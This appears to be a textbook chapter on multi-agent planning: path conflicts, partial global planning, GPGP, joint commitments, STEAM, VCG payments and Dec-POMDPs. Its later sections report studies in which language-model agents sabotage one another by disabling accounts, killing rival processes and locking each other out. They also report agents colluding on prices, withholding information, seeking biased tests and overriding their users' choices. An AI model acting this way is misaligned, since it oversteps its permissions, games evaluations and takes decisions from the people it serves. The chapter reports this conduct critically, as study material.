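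Li and colleagues solved this with a rule that covers the whole corridor. Suppose the corridor has length 3 and each robot alone could reach its far end at step 4. If one robot goes first, the other can enter at step 5 at the earliest and reach its far end at step 8. So in every safe plan, at least one robot reaches its far end at step 8 or later. The algorithm makes two copies of the plan, one for each robot, and in each copy bans that robot from its far end until step 8. This resolves the conflict with a single split.

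Open spaces can also make planning harder. Sharon and colleagues compared conflict-based search with two other methods on maps from a video game, and it did best on the map with many corridors and worst on the one with large open spaces. Robots crossing an open space can have many equally short paths that all collide. In one small example, two robots have four shortest paths each, and all sixteen combinations collide. Conflict-based search expanded 54 positions, while the joint search expanded only 8. Li and colleagues added a similar rule for open rectangles, and their rules together cut the number of plans examined by up to four orders of magnitude.

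In an extension by Sharon and colleagues, the planner merges two robots into one unit once their planned paths have collided more than a set number of times, and then searches their combined moves. This limits the exponential growth in computation to the robots that get in each other's way. Planning for one robot at a time and treating the paths already chosen as blocked takes less computation, but the last robots may be left without a path even if a safe plan for all of them exists.

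### Messages, uncertainty and private aims

All these results assume that the planner knows the whole situation and that actions always have the expected effects. In Brafman and Domshlak's algorithm, agents need to share only their commitments, not their private plans. Several agents could solve the constraint problem together, but Brafman and Domshlak left open how many messages this would take. Planning that takes little computation may therefore still require many messages.

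Uncertainty makes it harder to judge how much agents depend on each other. A truck that may break down affects its neighbour through the chance that the parcel arrives late, as well as through what it has promised to do. In *Towards a Unifying Characterization for Quantifying Weak Coupling in Dec-POMDPs*, Witwicki and Durfee look for measures of coupling for agents that plan under uncertainty.

The agents also need a shared objective. Conflict-based search minimises the team's total travel time, so it may make one robot wait for several others. Two companies that share a warehouse might not accept such a plan, and each could gain by misreporting where its robots need to go.

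## Revising plans while acting

A joint plan starts to go out of date as soon as the agents act on it, because actions fail, new tasks arrive and steps take longer than expected. A robot working alone has only its own plan to repair, but in a team, other agents' plans may depend on the part that changed, so one repair can make another necessary. For example, if R1 drops its goods on the way to the door, R2 waits for a signal that does not come. If R2 then gives up and takes the far door, it may meet a third robot whose plan assumed that door would be free.

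Agents can prepare for trouble by adding alternative branches to their plans, but someone has to check how the branches fit together. The number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents, although many combinations may never occur in practice. Alternatively, the whole team can stop to plan and coordinate again whenever something goes wrong. If ten agents stop for two minutes, each deviation uses up 20 minutes of agent time.

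Agents that have coordinated only at an abstract level can change the details of their own plans independently. If the robots have agreed only that R1 goes through the door before R2, R1 can change how it picks up its goods without telling anyone. When a change does affect other agents, the team has to revise the joint plan while carrying it out, which researchers call distributed continual planning.

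### Partial global planning

Durfee and Lesser developed partial global planning for the vehicle-tracking sensor networks described earlier. At the start, no node knows what the others are tracking or whether their work relates to its own.

Suppose a vehicle drives along six stretches of road. The western node hears it on stretches 1 to 4 and the eastern node on stretches 3 to 6. Interpreting the sound from one stretch takes ten minutes. If each node works through its own stretches in order, both finish after 40 minutes, and both have interpreted stretches 3 and 4. With partial global planning, they go through these steps:

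1. Each node makes a local plan. The plan may have branches, because later steps depend on what earlier ones find.
2. It summarises the plan as a node-plan, which gives the main steps and their expected times but not the details of how it will do them.
3. The nodes exchange node-plans.
4. Each node that receives them looks for goals that could be parts of one larger goal. Here the two tracks may belong to the same vehicle. The larger goal is a "partial global goal", since the nodes may know only part of it.
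5. The node lays the steps of the related node-plans side by side in a partial global plan.
6. It reorders the steps to avoid repeated work and to produce useful results early.
7. It plans which node should send which result, to whom and when.
8. Each node adjusts its local plan to match and carries on working. When its plans change enough, the cycle starts again.

In step 6, the node rates each action by how long it will take, how useful its result will be to other nodes, and how likely another node is to have already done the work. For each action, it then looks for a higher-rated one later in the same node's plan and swaps the two. If the swaps improve the total rating, it keeps the new order and tries again. This search is quick but can miss the best order.

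In the example, a good order is for the western node to work through stretches 1, 2 and 3 while the eastern node works backwards through 6, 5 and 4, which covers the whole road in 30 minutes without repeating any work. But if the eastern node's data on stretch 5 were poor, the western node might do better to start with stretch 4, because its result there would show the eastern node where to look.

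Step 7 builds a tree of messages by repeatedly combining whichever two results can be brought together earliest. Suppose four nodes finish their parts at minutes 10, 20, 30 and 40, and a message takes five minutes. The first node sends its result to the second, which combines it with its own at minute 20 and sends the combined result to the third. The third adds its own result and sends everything to the fourth, which has the complete map at minute 40, as soon as it finishes its own part. This takes three messages, whereas sending every node's result to every other node would take twelve.

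### A coordinator or a group of peers

The same eight steps work with or without a central planner. A separate description, the meta-level organisation, lists which nodes need to see a given node's plans and which nodes may impose new plans on others. Designers can change this description without changing the rest of the method.

When one of four nodes acts as coordinator, the other three send it their node-plans. It builds the partial global plan and sends each of them a copy, which takes six messages in total. Without a coordinator, each node sends its node-plan to the other three, which takes twelve messages, and each builds the partial global plan itself. If the nodes have the same information and use the same procedure, they arrive at the same plan. If some node-plans arrive late, the nodes may work from different plans for a while. Planning this way takes more messages and repeats computation,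 but the nodes do not have to wait for a coordinator or risk losing it.

Nodes can also use partial global plans to reassign work. An overloaded node can propose a plan in which another node takes over some of its tasks, and that node can accept the plan or send back a modified version. The resulting agreement resembles a contract, but the nodes reach it through the plans they already exchange rather than an auction.

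### How large a change should trigger replanning

Durfee and Lesser (1988), in *Predictability Versus Responsiveness*, describe a trade-off between agents being predictable enough for others to plan around and responsive enough to deal with surprises. When a plan changes, the agents must decide whether revising the partial global plan is worth the time and effort, or whether to keep working from a slightly outdated version. The designer sets a threshold for how far an agent's timing can drift before the drift counts as a change.

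Suppose four agents work in a chain, and each needs a result from the one before. The first agent makes ten deliveries. Eight are one minute late and two are ten minutes late. If it warns the others of a delay, each of the three spends two minutes rearranging its tasks and can then do other useful work while it waits. If it doesn't, each sits idle for the length of the delay. The table shows the agent time lost.

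| The agent reports delays longer than | Replanning | Waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 60 min | 0 min | 60 min |
| 5 minutes | 12 min | 24 min | 36 min |
| 15 minutes | 0 min | 84 min | 84 min |

Here a warning is worth sending only if the delay is longer than two minutes. The first row also understates the danger of a very low threshold, because it includes only one round of changes per warning. If the last agent's new plan affects the first agent, a second round follows, and a series of tiny improvements can take more effort than it saves.

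Agents also have to measure delays against the version of the plan that the other agents have. An agent that compares each new estimate only with its previous one could slip by one minute eight times without ever reporting a delay, leaving the others to expect its result eight minutes too early.

Partial global planning suits tasks where agents can recover from some uncoordinated work, because the team may never settle on a stable set of plans. It would be a poor choice for air traffic control, which requires a guarantee that aircraft have compatible plans before acting on them.

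Some teams have to adapt without exchanging messages. An agent can watch what another is doing and infer its plan, or make the choice it expects the other to make. Two delivery robots that need to hand over a parcel might both go to a central hub because it is the obvious place to meet. These guesses are usually less reliable than messages.

### Promises instead of whole schedules

Partial global planning was designed for one kind of problem. Its agents exchanged complete schedules at a fixed level of detail, and an outside program told them when the work was finished. Decker and Lesser (1995), in *Designing a Family of Coordination Algorithms*, developed a more general version called generalised partial global planning, or GPGP. Each agent keeps its own scheduler, which decides what the agent does and when. A separate coordination module adds constraints to the scheduler, mostly commitments.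 For example, an agent might promise a result by time 7 with a quality of at least 45. If messages take one unit of time, the receiver plans to have it at time 8, without needing to know how the first agent will produce it.

GPGP represents work in a language called TÆMS (Task Analysis, Environment Modeling, and Simulation). A task group has a deadline and branches into tasks, which branch into methods, the actions that agents carry out. Each method has a duration and a quality. A task's quality can be the maximum of its parts' qualities, so that one good part is enough, or the minimum, so that all the parts have to be done. The agents try to maximise total quality, and quality achieved after the deadline does not count.

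TÆMS also describes how one piece of work affects another:

- If a task enables another, the second produces no quality unless the first is done before it.
- If a task facilitates another, doing it first makes the second quicker or better.
- If a task hinders another, doing it first makes the second slower or worse.

Each relation can have a strength, so TÆMS can express how tightly two agents are coupled. In one of Decker and Lesser's examples, agent A has a method that takes 5 units of time and has a quality of 100. Agent B has a method that facilitates it, and promises the result by time 5. With B's result, A's method takes half as long and its quality rises by half. If A waits until time 5, it can finish at 7.5 with a quality of 150. If the deadline is time 7, A should start at once and accept a quality of 100.

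The decision also depends on how likely B is to keep its promise. Suppose the deadline is time 8. If B's result has not arrived by time 5, A has too little time left to do the work without it and ends up with nothing. Waiting is therefore better only if the probability that B delivers on time is more than two thirds. The original GPGP ignored this uncertainty. *Evolution of the GPGP/TÆMS Domain-Independent Coordination Framework* (Lesser, Decker and colleagues, 2004) describes extensions that partly account for it and also let agents negotiate over several messages instead of one.

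GPGP has five coordination mechanisms, which designers can switch on or off separately:

1. Agents tell each other about those of their private tasks that affect other agents.
2. They send results, either only the promised ones or more.
3. When several agents plan to do the same work, one does it and sends the result to the others.
4. When one agent's work enables another's, the first agent commits to a deadline, as early as it can manage.
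5. When one agent's work facilitates another's, the first agent also commits to a deadline, but can give up this commitment more easily.

In the third mechanism, agents settle who does the shared work without negotiating. Each agent that intends to do it announces a commitment, then waits long enough for any competing announcement to arrive. If two commitments are equally good, both agents apply the same rule, such as keeping the method with the smallest identification number. The losing agent drops the work without sending another message. The mechanism relies on every message arriving.

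When an agent's scheduler cannot keep every commitment, it produces several possible schedules, and the coordination module may break a commitment if this increases total quality. Where possible, the module offers a later deadline or a lower quality instead, and tells the agents that were relying on the commitment. One weakness is that a commitment may be worth more to the receiver than to the agent that made it. Decker and Lesser suggest that the receiver could report the higher value back, so that the first agent takes it into account.

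Decker and Lesser say that a broken commitment generally does not set off changes in one schedule after another. Agents break the least important commitments first, their schedulers can often find another way to do the same work, and they have too little time before their deadlines to keep rescheduling. Decker and Lesser had observed this pattern in their simulations but had not yet analysed it.

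### What coordination gained in simulation

Decker and Lesser compared three arrangements on 300 randomly generated problems: agents that used all five mechanisms, agents that used none and only broadcast their results, and a central scheduler with complete information.

| Compared with agents using all five mechanisms | Higher quality | Same | Lower quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central scheduler | 57% | 36% | 7% |
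| Agents with no mechanisms | 8% | 71% | 21% |

On average, the coordinated agents achieved 85% of the quality of the central scheduler and 1.14 times the quality of the uncoordinated agents. Coordination improved quality only a little, but it saved a lot of work. The coordinated agents spent less time executing methods in 72% of the problems, mainly because they avoided duplicating work.

The test favoured both alternatives to GPGP. The central scheduler was given a complete picture of the problem without having to gather it, and Decker and Lesser kept the problems small so that it could finish in a reasonable time. They also kept deadline pressure low and used few enabling relations, which helped the uncoordinated agents. The central scheduler did not have to deal with tasks that changed during a run, so the 85% figure is weak evidence of how well the two arrangements recover from unexpected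 changes.

In 250 other problems, Decker and Lesser varied how often a task needed all its parts and how often one task enabled another. The coordinated agents' advantage grew as more tasks needed all their parts. When any one part will do, an agent can often succeed without the other agents.

The fifth mechanism, for facilitating relations, made no difference to quality in 132 of 234 problems. In the other 102, agents with it did significantly better overall. Decker and Lesser also ran all 72 combinations of settings in 63 randomly chosen environments. Agents with every mechanism did not differ significantly in quality or missed deadlines from agents that made no promises about facilitating work, but only half of these environments contained any facilitating relations.

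In a sixth mechanism, agents attach their current workload to their commitments so that the least busy agent takes on shared work. This rarely changed finishing times when the work was spread evenly, but was more likely to help as loads became more uneven. The extra information is therefore worth sending mainly when agents cannot guess one another's loads.

GPGP also needs tasks that are long compared with the time it takes to coordinate them. Lesser and colleagues describe suitable uses, including a made-to-order production line for backpacks and scheduling aircraft service teams. One team cannot refuel an aircraft while another is rearming it, and every aircraft must be ready by its launch time.

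### Keeping a schedule or choosing the next job

If plans go out of date quickly, agents could work without a schedule and choose each job when they are free. Later researchers compared agents with and without schedules on problems in a version of TÆMS, where the outcome and duration of each action were uncertain.

Carnegie Mellon's agents kept schedules with flexible times. Suppose an agent can start a job at any time between minute 10 and minute 15 without affecting the rest of its schedule. If the result it needs arrives at minute 14, it starts then, but if the result arrives at minute 16, it has to reschedule. The schedule itself therefore sets the threshold for replanning, which rises with the amount of slack. When an agent has to reschedule, it looks for a high-quality schedule that changes as little as possible, and tells only the agents whose work depends on the change. A further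 layer looks for improvements that need several agents to change their schedules together.

Maheswaran, Szekely and colleagues argue in *Predictability & Criticality Metrics for Coordination in Complex Environments* (2008) that limited computing, limited communication and each agent's partial view make effective strategies extremely hard to find. Their group also developed a dispatch approach, in which agents decide what to do next as the situation develops. On artificial problems where location did not matter, dispatching had done better than Carnegie Mellon's schedules.

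In 2010, Barbulescu, Rubinstein and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon repeated the comparison with tasks in different places, so agents had to travel. Each agent started with a list of tasks, and the agents had to revise their schedules together as some tasks failed and new ones appeared. On a range of problems that mixed tasks tied to a place with tasks that could be done anywhere, the agents that scheduled ahead did better than the dispatchers.

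Travel time can make the order of jobs matter. Suppose an agent has 30 minutes, and each job takes five. One job, worth 6 points, is ten minutes' travel to the east. Two others, worth 5 points each, are side by side ten minutes to the west. An agent that takes the most valuable job first goes east, finishes at minute 15 and cannot reach the western jobs in time, so it earns 6 points. An agent that plans ahead goes west and earns 10. Without travel, either agent could do all three jobs in 15 minutes, in any order.

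An agent that chooses one job at a time loses little when it can switch freely between jobs, but it can lose a lot when one choice rules out others. A schedule helps with such choices even if the agent later has to revise it.

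## Agents whose goals or intentions conflict

The methods so far have mostly assumed that agents work for the team and will therefore change their schedules to suit it. Agents can be at odds in three ways. Two delivery robots that meet at a door share a goal, and only their plans clash. If one robot has orders to keep a door open and another has orders to keep it shut, their goals are incompatible, so no schedule can satisfy both. If a robot has the door code but does not send it to a robot waiting outside, their goals and plans do not conflict, but the first does not help the second.

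Better planning and more messages can fix the clash at the door, but the dispute over whether the door stays open needs a decision about whose order counts. The robot waiting for the code needs the other robot to have an instruction or incentive to send it.

### Why members of a team must report

Agents who share a goal can still fail to act as a team. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990) show this in *On Acting Together* with two drivers, A and B, who travel in convoy. A is to lead until B knows the way home. Both intend this, and each knows that the other does. But if A realises that A doesn't know where B lives, the arrangement doesn't stop A from speeding off. Nor does it stop B from pulling over without telling A once B recognises the road.

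The convoy can also fail when neither of these things happens. If B stops because of engine trouble, A may conclude that B knows the way and drive on. If A makes an unexpected turn, B may conclude that A is lost and look for another way home.

Levesque and colleagues' remedy is a joint commitment. A team is jointly committed to a goal if:

- The members mutually believe that the goal is not yet achieved. Mutual belief means that each member believes it, believes that the others believe it, and so on without end.
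- They mutually believe that they all want to achieve it.
- Until they mutually believe that the goal is achieved, impossible or pointless, each member either still pursues it or has privately found out that it is achieved or impossible and is trying to make this mutually believed.

The last condition requires each driver to tell the other when the job is over. When B recognises the road, B can stop following, but then has the goal of making sure A knows, and keeps it until A does. Because A can rely on this, A can go on leading after losing sight of B for a while. Without that assurance, each driver would do best to quit at the first doubt, and the convoy would break up.

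The theory assumes that members can always make a belief mutual, and it does not account for the effort this takes. It also requires trust, so if A suspects that B has some other aim, there is no joint commitment, even if B is sincere. Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Teamwork*, contrast the convoy with ordinary traffic, in which drivers coordinate through signs and rules but do not act as a team. Two delivery robots that keep to separate doors are like these drivers, and they have nothing to report because neither relies on the other.

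*Collaborative plans for complex group action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996) presents SharedPlans, a theory that emphasises how the parts of a task fit together. In its example, Kate and Dan make dinner, with Kate making the appetiser, Dan making lasagne, and both making the dessert. They have a collaborative plan if they agree on a recipe, which may still have gaps, if they intend the whole dinner and each other's dishes to succeed, and if there is a plan for each step. Kate does not need to know how Dan makes lasagne, but because she intends his dish to succeed, she has to watch for clashes, such as both of them needing the same pan at once, and tell him if she sees one. If nobody has taken on a step, the members of a group still intend it to be done, so they volunteer or ask someone else.

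### When a message is worth sending

Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork* lists failures that occurred when simulated helicopter pilots did not report to their teammates during military training exercises in 1995 and 1996. One commander broke off a fight and flew home without telling the rest of the company, which stayed at the battle position. When a lone scout crashed into a hillside, the others waited indefinitely for its report. Another pilot shot an enemy vehicle and told nobody, so the team planned an unnecessary detour around it.

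Tambe's group first wrote a special coordination plan for each failure, but new failures kept appearing as the missions became more complex. Tambe then built STEAM, a set of about 300 general rules based mainly on joint intentions, which are shared commitments to carry out an action. Before a team action, the leader broadcasts a request to commit to it, and nobody starts until all the others have broadcast their agreement. Any member that finds that the action is finished, impossible or pointless broadcasts this to the rest. Tambe reused all the rules unchanged in a second helicopter task, but only 38% of them in simulated football.

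If a company of eight helicopters follows this procedure in full, each team action takes nine broadcasts, eight to start it and one to end it. Tambe's attack program has 17 team actions. If the whole company carried out each of them once, it would send 153 broadcasts just to coordinate.

STEAM therefore compares the cost of sending a message with the expected loss from staying silent. Let B be the value to the team of ending an action together, C the cost of a message, M the team's loss if some members carry on because they do not know the action should end, and p the probability that they do not already know. Sending the message is worth B − C and silence is worth B − p × M on average, so an agent should send the message only if p × M is greater than C.

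For example, suppose sending a message carries a penalty of 1, and confusion about a landmark carries a penalty of 10. In clear weather, a pilot passing the landmark can be 95% sure that the others have seen it too. The expected penalty for silence is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so the pilot stays silent. In fog, the chance that the others missed it might rise to 50%. The expected penalty would then be 5, so the pilot would report it. If the pilot sees an enemy tank in clear weather and the penalty for confusion is 500, the expected penalty for silence is 25, so the pilot reports the tank. STEAM makes this comparison with rough values of low, medium and high instead of exact numbers.

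Tambe compared a team that used this rule with one that always sent the messages and one that sent them only when the penalty was high. The team that always sent them used 10 to 20 times as many messages as the team with the rule. With more than six helicopters in the attack task, it could no longer run in real time on the computer Tambe gave each team. The team that sent them only in high-penalty cases got stuck on its way to the battle position. In a transport mission it succeeded with one or two messages, fewer than the team with the rule, but it failed when the transports arrived late.

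The saving depends on good estimates. Designers have to supply the penalties, and an agent judges what its teammates know by assuming that those nearby see what it sees. If members prefer different actions, STEAM does not let them negotiate, and everyone adopts the leader's choice.

### Agreeing without negotiation

Copies of one language model can sometimes resolve a conflict without a leader or negotiation, because they tend to give the same answer. Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*, tested this with two to six simulated robots on a grid, each of which had to reach a different goal. Each robot used its own copy of a model to rank the goals, then sent its ranking to the others once. When several robots wanted the same goal, each copy named the robot that should get it, without seeing the others' answers. If all the copies named the same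 robot, it got the goal. If not, they tried once more, and if they still disagreed, the program picked a robot at random.

Suppose R1 is 3 steps from goal G and 5 from goal H, while R2 is 4 steps from G and 8 from H. Both prefer G. A rule that always favours the lower-numbered robot gives G to R1, and R2 then takes 8 steps to reach H. If both robots' planners assign G to R2 instead, R2 reaches G after 4 steps and R1 reaches H after 5, so the team finishes three steps sooner.

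Over 8,511 conflicts, five of the seven models agreed at the first attempt more than 90% of the time. The larger of two Gemma 4 models agreed in 99% of its conflicts. The two Llama models agreed in only 71% and 61%, not far above the 50% expected from coin tosses. Teams of every model finished on average 0.3 to 2.8 steps sooner than teams using the lower-number rule. Teams of the two Gemma 4 models took 13.7 and 13.8 steps, compared with 13.2 for the best possible assignment.

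The method works partly because it asks every agent for the same answer, the name of the winner. Similar agents do badly when they need to act differently from one another, as in the Dining Philosophers task. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) also reports that when 30 copies of a model started building a game together at the same moment, 18 of them chose the same name for their code branch.

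Sinishaw and colleagues tested only teams of identical models, told each copy that the others were identical, and used a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's answers, so it is uncertain whether different models would agree as often. They might if agreement comes from each model working out the better choice. The prompts contained the travel distances and the value of each outcome, and the Gemma models nearly always picked the best winner. If one model picked the better of two winners 97% of the time, another did so 95% of the time, and their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree in 0.97 × 0.95 + 0.03 × 0.05, or about 92%, of conflicts.

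Ties are a greater risk. If both possible winners are equally good, reasoning cannot settle the choice, and agreement depends on default choices that may differ between models. Teams that mix models could avoid this by giving every robot the same short program, which picks the best winner from the distances and breaks ties by number.

### Arbiters, negotiation and payments

If the agents' goals are incompatible, they cannot all succeed, however well they predict one another. An arbiter with authority over all of them can choose among the goals, but it has to rely on what the agents report, and agents that work for different owners may gain by exaggerating.

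In ICAPS's *Proceedings of the 1st Workshop on Distributed and Multi-Agent Planning* (2013), published by the main conference on automated planning, Nissim and Brafman illustrate this with three delivery agents and two packages. Suppose the agents are trucks with different owners, and each can make one trip with one package. Their costs, including loading, driving and unloading, are:

| | Package 1 | Package 2 |
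|---|---|---|
| Truck 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Truck 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Truck 3 | 5 | 5 |

The lowest-cost plan gives package 1 to truck 1 and package 2 to truck 2, at a total cost of 6. An arbiter that knew the true costs would order this plan.

If the customer negotiates instead, any price between 3 and 5 for package 1 leaves both the customer and truck 1's owner better off than using truck 3. But the owner gains by claiming that the trip costs nearly 5, and the customer gains by pretending to have a better offer. If the owner holds out for 6, the customer takes truck 3, and the two deliveries cost 8 instead of 6.

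The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, named after three economists, removes the reason to exaggerate. It has three steps:

1. The agents report their costs, and the planner finds the cheapest plan.
2. For each agent, the planner also finds the cheapest plan that does without it.
3. It pays each agent the amount by which its presence lowers the other agents' costs.

Without truck 1, the best plan uses trucks 2 and 3 and costs 8. With truck 1, the others spend 3. Truck 1 therefore receives 8 − 3 = 5 and, after its own costs of 3, makes a profit of 2. The same calculation gives truck 2 a profit of 2. Truck 3 receives nothing, because the best plan costs 6 with or without it.

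Truck 1's payment does not depend on the cost it reports. If it claims a cost of 4, it still gets the job and receives 5. If it claims 6, the plan with truck 3 looks cheaper, and truck 1 loses its profit. Claiming too little does not help either. If truck 3 claims it can deliver package 1 for 2, it wins the job and receives 3, but the trip costs it 5.

In return for this honesty, the customer pays the two trucks a total of 10 for a plan that costs 6. Each truck gets the highest price that the customer would have accepted in a negotiation. If there were no truck 3, every plan would need truck 1, and the rule would set no limit on truck 1's payment. Nissim and Brafman recommend the rule where several agents have similar abilities and costs, or where a good plan matters much more than its price.

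The rule also works only if agents do not collude. If truck 3 agreed to report a cost of 9 for package 1, the best plan without truck 1 would seem to cost 10 instead of 8, and truck 1's payment would rise from 5 to 7. Collusion is a real risk with language models. In a pricing game in the same Anthropic report, three to eight agents sold goods that cost each of them the same amount. When they had a private channel, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3, and even without any channel they matched one another's prices to the penny through the public listings.

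Planning takes more computation under this rule, because the planner has to solve the problem once with all the agents and then once more for each agent, with that agent left out. In Nissim and Brafman's tests, most problems took about as long as they did without the rule, but a few took 4 to 16 times as long.

In a second version, the agents keep their costs and methods private instead of revealing them to a central planner. Each searches through its own actions and passes partial plans to the others, encrypting its private details if it wishes. When the agents look for the best plan without one agent, they ignore that agent's messages, so it cannot influence its own payment. They then tell a bank, which they still have to trust, only how much their own costs change. Most problems took about four times as long as with a central planner, and one took 18 times as long. The guarantee is also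 weaker, because honesty is an agent's best policy only if the others follow the procedure, whereas with a central planner it is the best policy whatever the others do.

Payments settle conflicts when money can compensate the losing agent. They are less useful for an agent whose only aim is to carry out an order.

### Contradictory orders

Anthropic created such a conflict in an experiment published in August 2026. It ordered three copies of a model to rewrite the same Python backend of a service, each in a different language. Each copy had its own machine, the program ran on a fourth, and no copy knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran the test 120 times for each model, for up to four hours each time. Coding agents sometimes overwrite one another's files by accident, but here each copy could finish its task only by undoing the others' work.

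With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another. They disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly found and shut down rival programs, and disguised their own code as another copy's. Some runs ended when one copy locked the others out, and others when all but one copy gave up or all three agreed to a truce.

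Most runs with the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unsettled after four hours, by which time the three copies had used twelve hours of agent time. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the stronger Mythos models mostly ended within two hours, and 98% of the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In some runs that ended in a truce, a Mythos copy had first locked the others out and only later reversed this. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better coordinated, and that they can take forceful action more quickly.

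Copies often reached a truce once they recognised that the others had conflicting orders and were not hostile. They then apologised in notes left with the code, removed their sabotage and asked a person to step in. They had been hostile because they did not know one another's orders. Whoever gave the three orders could have found the contradiction by comparing three sentences, and a central planner assigning the work would have been well placed to do so.

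In several runs, copies of Mythos 5 negotiated a different solution, agreeing to rewrite the program in all three languages and keep the version that performed best. The copy working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust, and noted that it should avoid being seen as "metric shopping". The copies working in Go and TypeScript lost, accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions.

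This contest ended the conflict without sabotage, and everyone may well have wanted a fast program. But the losing copies gave up a choice that belonged to their users. A user might have chosen TypeScript because the staff knew it, which a speed test would not measure. Asking the users would have taken one question and some waiting. Anthropic counts both kinds of ending as truces, so the 98% does not show how often the users kept control of the decision. All the runs used one scenario and three copies of the same model.

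### When helping costs nothing

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested agents that had no reason to conflict. Ten copies of a model played 20 rounds of an office game. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task needed four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. A public directory listed who held what. Sending a piece was free, and the sender kept the information. The instructions told every agent to cooperate and maximise the total revenue.

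The best policy was to request every missing piece, answer every request and submit each finished task at once. A task then takes two rounds, so ten agents with two tasks each can finish about 200 tasks (10 agents × 2 tasks × 10 two-round cycles). A simple program that followed this policy finished 204. Teams of OpenAI's o3 managed 17% of that, and teams of the less capable o3-mini managed 50%.

Yadav and colleagues had a program take over one half of the exchange at a time to separate inability from withholding. When the program sent all the requests, a low score would point to withholding, because a model's failure to ask could no longer hold the team back. When the program answered all the requests, a low score would point to a failure to ask for information or submit tasks. The table shows each team's output as a share of the best result.

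| Model | Model does everything | Program sends requests | Program answers requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash was willing to help but bad at making requests. The o3 teams could do the work but did not pass on enough information. Yadav and colleagues found language about withholding or bargaining in 39% of the notes o3 wrote to itself, although nothing in the game was for sale. This share may be somewhat too high, because their search counted every use of the word "leverage". They found no such language in Gemini 2.5 Pro's notes.

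The test separates the two causes less cleanly for o3-mini. Its teams did much worse when the program sent the requests, which should not happen if they were simply withholding. They submitted only 61% of the tasks they had enough information to finish, down from 95%, probably because the many automatic requests distracted them. Only 0.1% of o3-mini's notes contained language about withholding. The o3 teams also left many finished tasks unsubmitted, so withholding does not explain all of their shortfall either.

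Yadav and colleagues then tried three remedies. Spelling out the best policy in the instructions raised o3's output by 83% and doubled GPT-5-mini's. Hiding other agents' earnings, public notices and each agent's own earlier notes raised o3-mini's output by 29% but reduced Claude Sonnet 4's by 15%. Paying the sender a bonus for each piece nearly tripled o3's output, to about half of the best result. They describe the bonus as 10% of a task's value, but a task needs four pieces, so the bonuses could reach 40% of what the task earned.

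The study tested eight models from 2025, too few to show whether more capable models cooperate less. The largest improvement for o3's teams, to 95%, came when a program answered every request instead of leaving the choice to o3. If the information is not secret, the agents could also put all of it in a shared store at the start, so that none of them would have to ask for it.

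## Agents that know different things

Two agents must each choose option A or B. Each option is equally likely to be the right one, and the team earns 1 if both agents choose correctly and 0 otherwise. Each agent has a private signal, such as a reading from its own sensor, that points to the right option 80% of the time. The signals err independently.

If each agent follows its own signal, both are right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the team earns 0.64 on average. The agents can't do better without messages. If agent 1 tells agent 2 its signal and both follow that signal, the team earns 0.80 on average. Agent 2 now ignores its own signal, so the gain comes entirely from the two choices matching.

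The agents could also exchange both signals. The signals agree 68% of the time, and both are right 64% of the time. In the other 32% they disagree, and because they are equally reliable, the agents can do no better than pick one by a fixed rule, which is right half the time. The total is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80, the same as with one message, so communication is worth at most 0.16 here.

It does add something in a team of three that all have to be right, because three signals can outvote a wrong one.

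| Arrangement | Two agents | Three agents |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows its own signal | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| All follow one agent's signal | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| All exchange signals and follow the majority | 0.80 | 0.90 |

Exchange also helps two agents that know how reliable their own signals are. Suppose half of each agent's readings are clear and right 90% of the time, and the other half are blurred and right 70% of the time. If both agents follow agent 1, they still earn 0.80. If they tell each other what they saw and how clearly, they can follow the clearer reading. They then rely on a blurred reading only when both are blurred, and earn 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.85.

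### Deciding over several steps

In most tasks, agents observe and act many times, and each action can change what everyone sees next. The standard model for this is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It consists of:

- a set of agents;
- a set of states that the world can be in;
- a set of actions for each agent;
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and the actions of all the agents;
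- a set of observations for each agent, and the probability of each combination of observations;
- one reward for the whole team, which depends on the state and everyone's actions;
- a number of steps.

The agents can agree on their policies beforehand, but each then acts only on its own observations. A policy gives an action for each possible history, which is the sequence of observations the agent has had so far.

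The number of policies grows very quickly with the number of steps. Suppose two agents each have two actions and two possible observations, and choose their first action before observing anything. Each agent has one possible history at the first step, two at the second and four at the third, or seven in all. It can choose either action for each history, which gives 2⁷ = 128 policies per agent and 128² = 16,384 joint policies. A fourth step adds eight histories per agent and raises the number of joint policies to 2³⁰, about 1.07 billion.

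A single controller that received both agents' observations and chose both actions would have even more policies, about 4.4 trillion for three steps, but an easier problem, because it can deal with each history separately. It works out the best pair of actions for every history at the last step, then moves back one step and repeats. Two separate agents can't do this, because agent 1's best action depends on what agent 2 will do, which depends on what agent 2 has seen, and agent 1 doesn't know that. If agent 2 changes its action for one history, the value of agent 1's actions changes for every history that could occur at the same time. The agents therefore have to choose whole policies together.

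Bernstein and colleagues (2002), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, worked out how much harder it is to find the best policies when agents know different things. The table compares their result with the two single-controller cases, for tasks with no more steps than states.

| Who decides | Complexity | What this means |
|---|---|---|
| One controller that sees the state | P-complete | Computing time grows polynomially |
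| One controller with partial observations | PSPACE-complete | Polynomial memory is enough, but every known method can take exponential time |
| Two or more agents, each with its own observations | NEXP-complete | No polynomial-time method exists |

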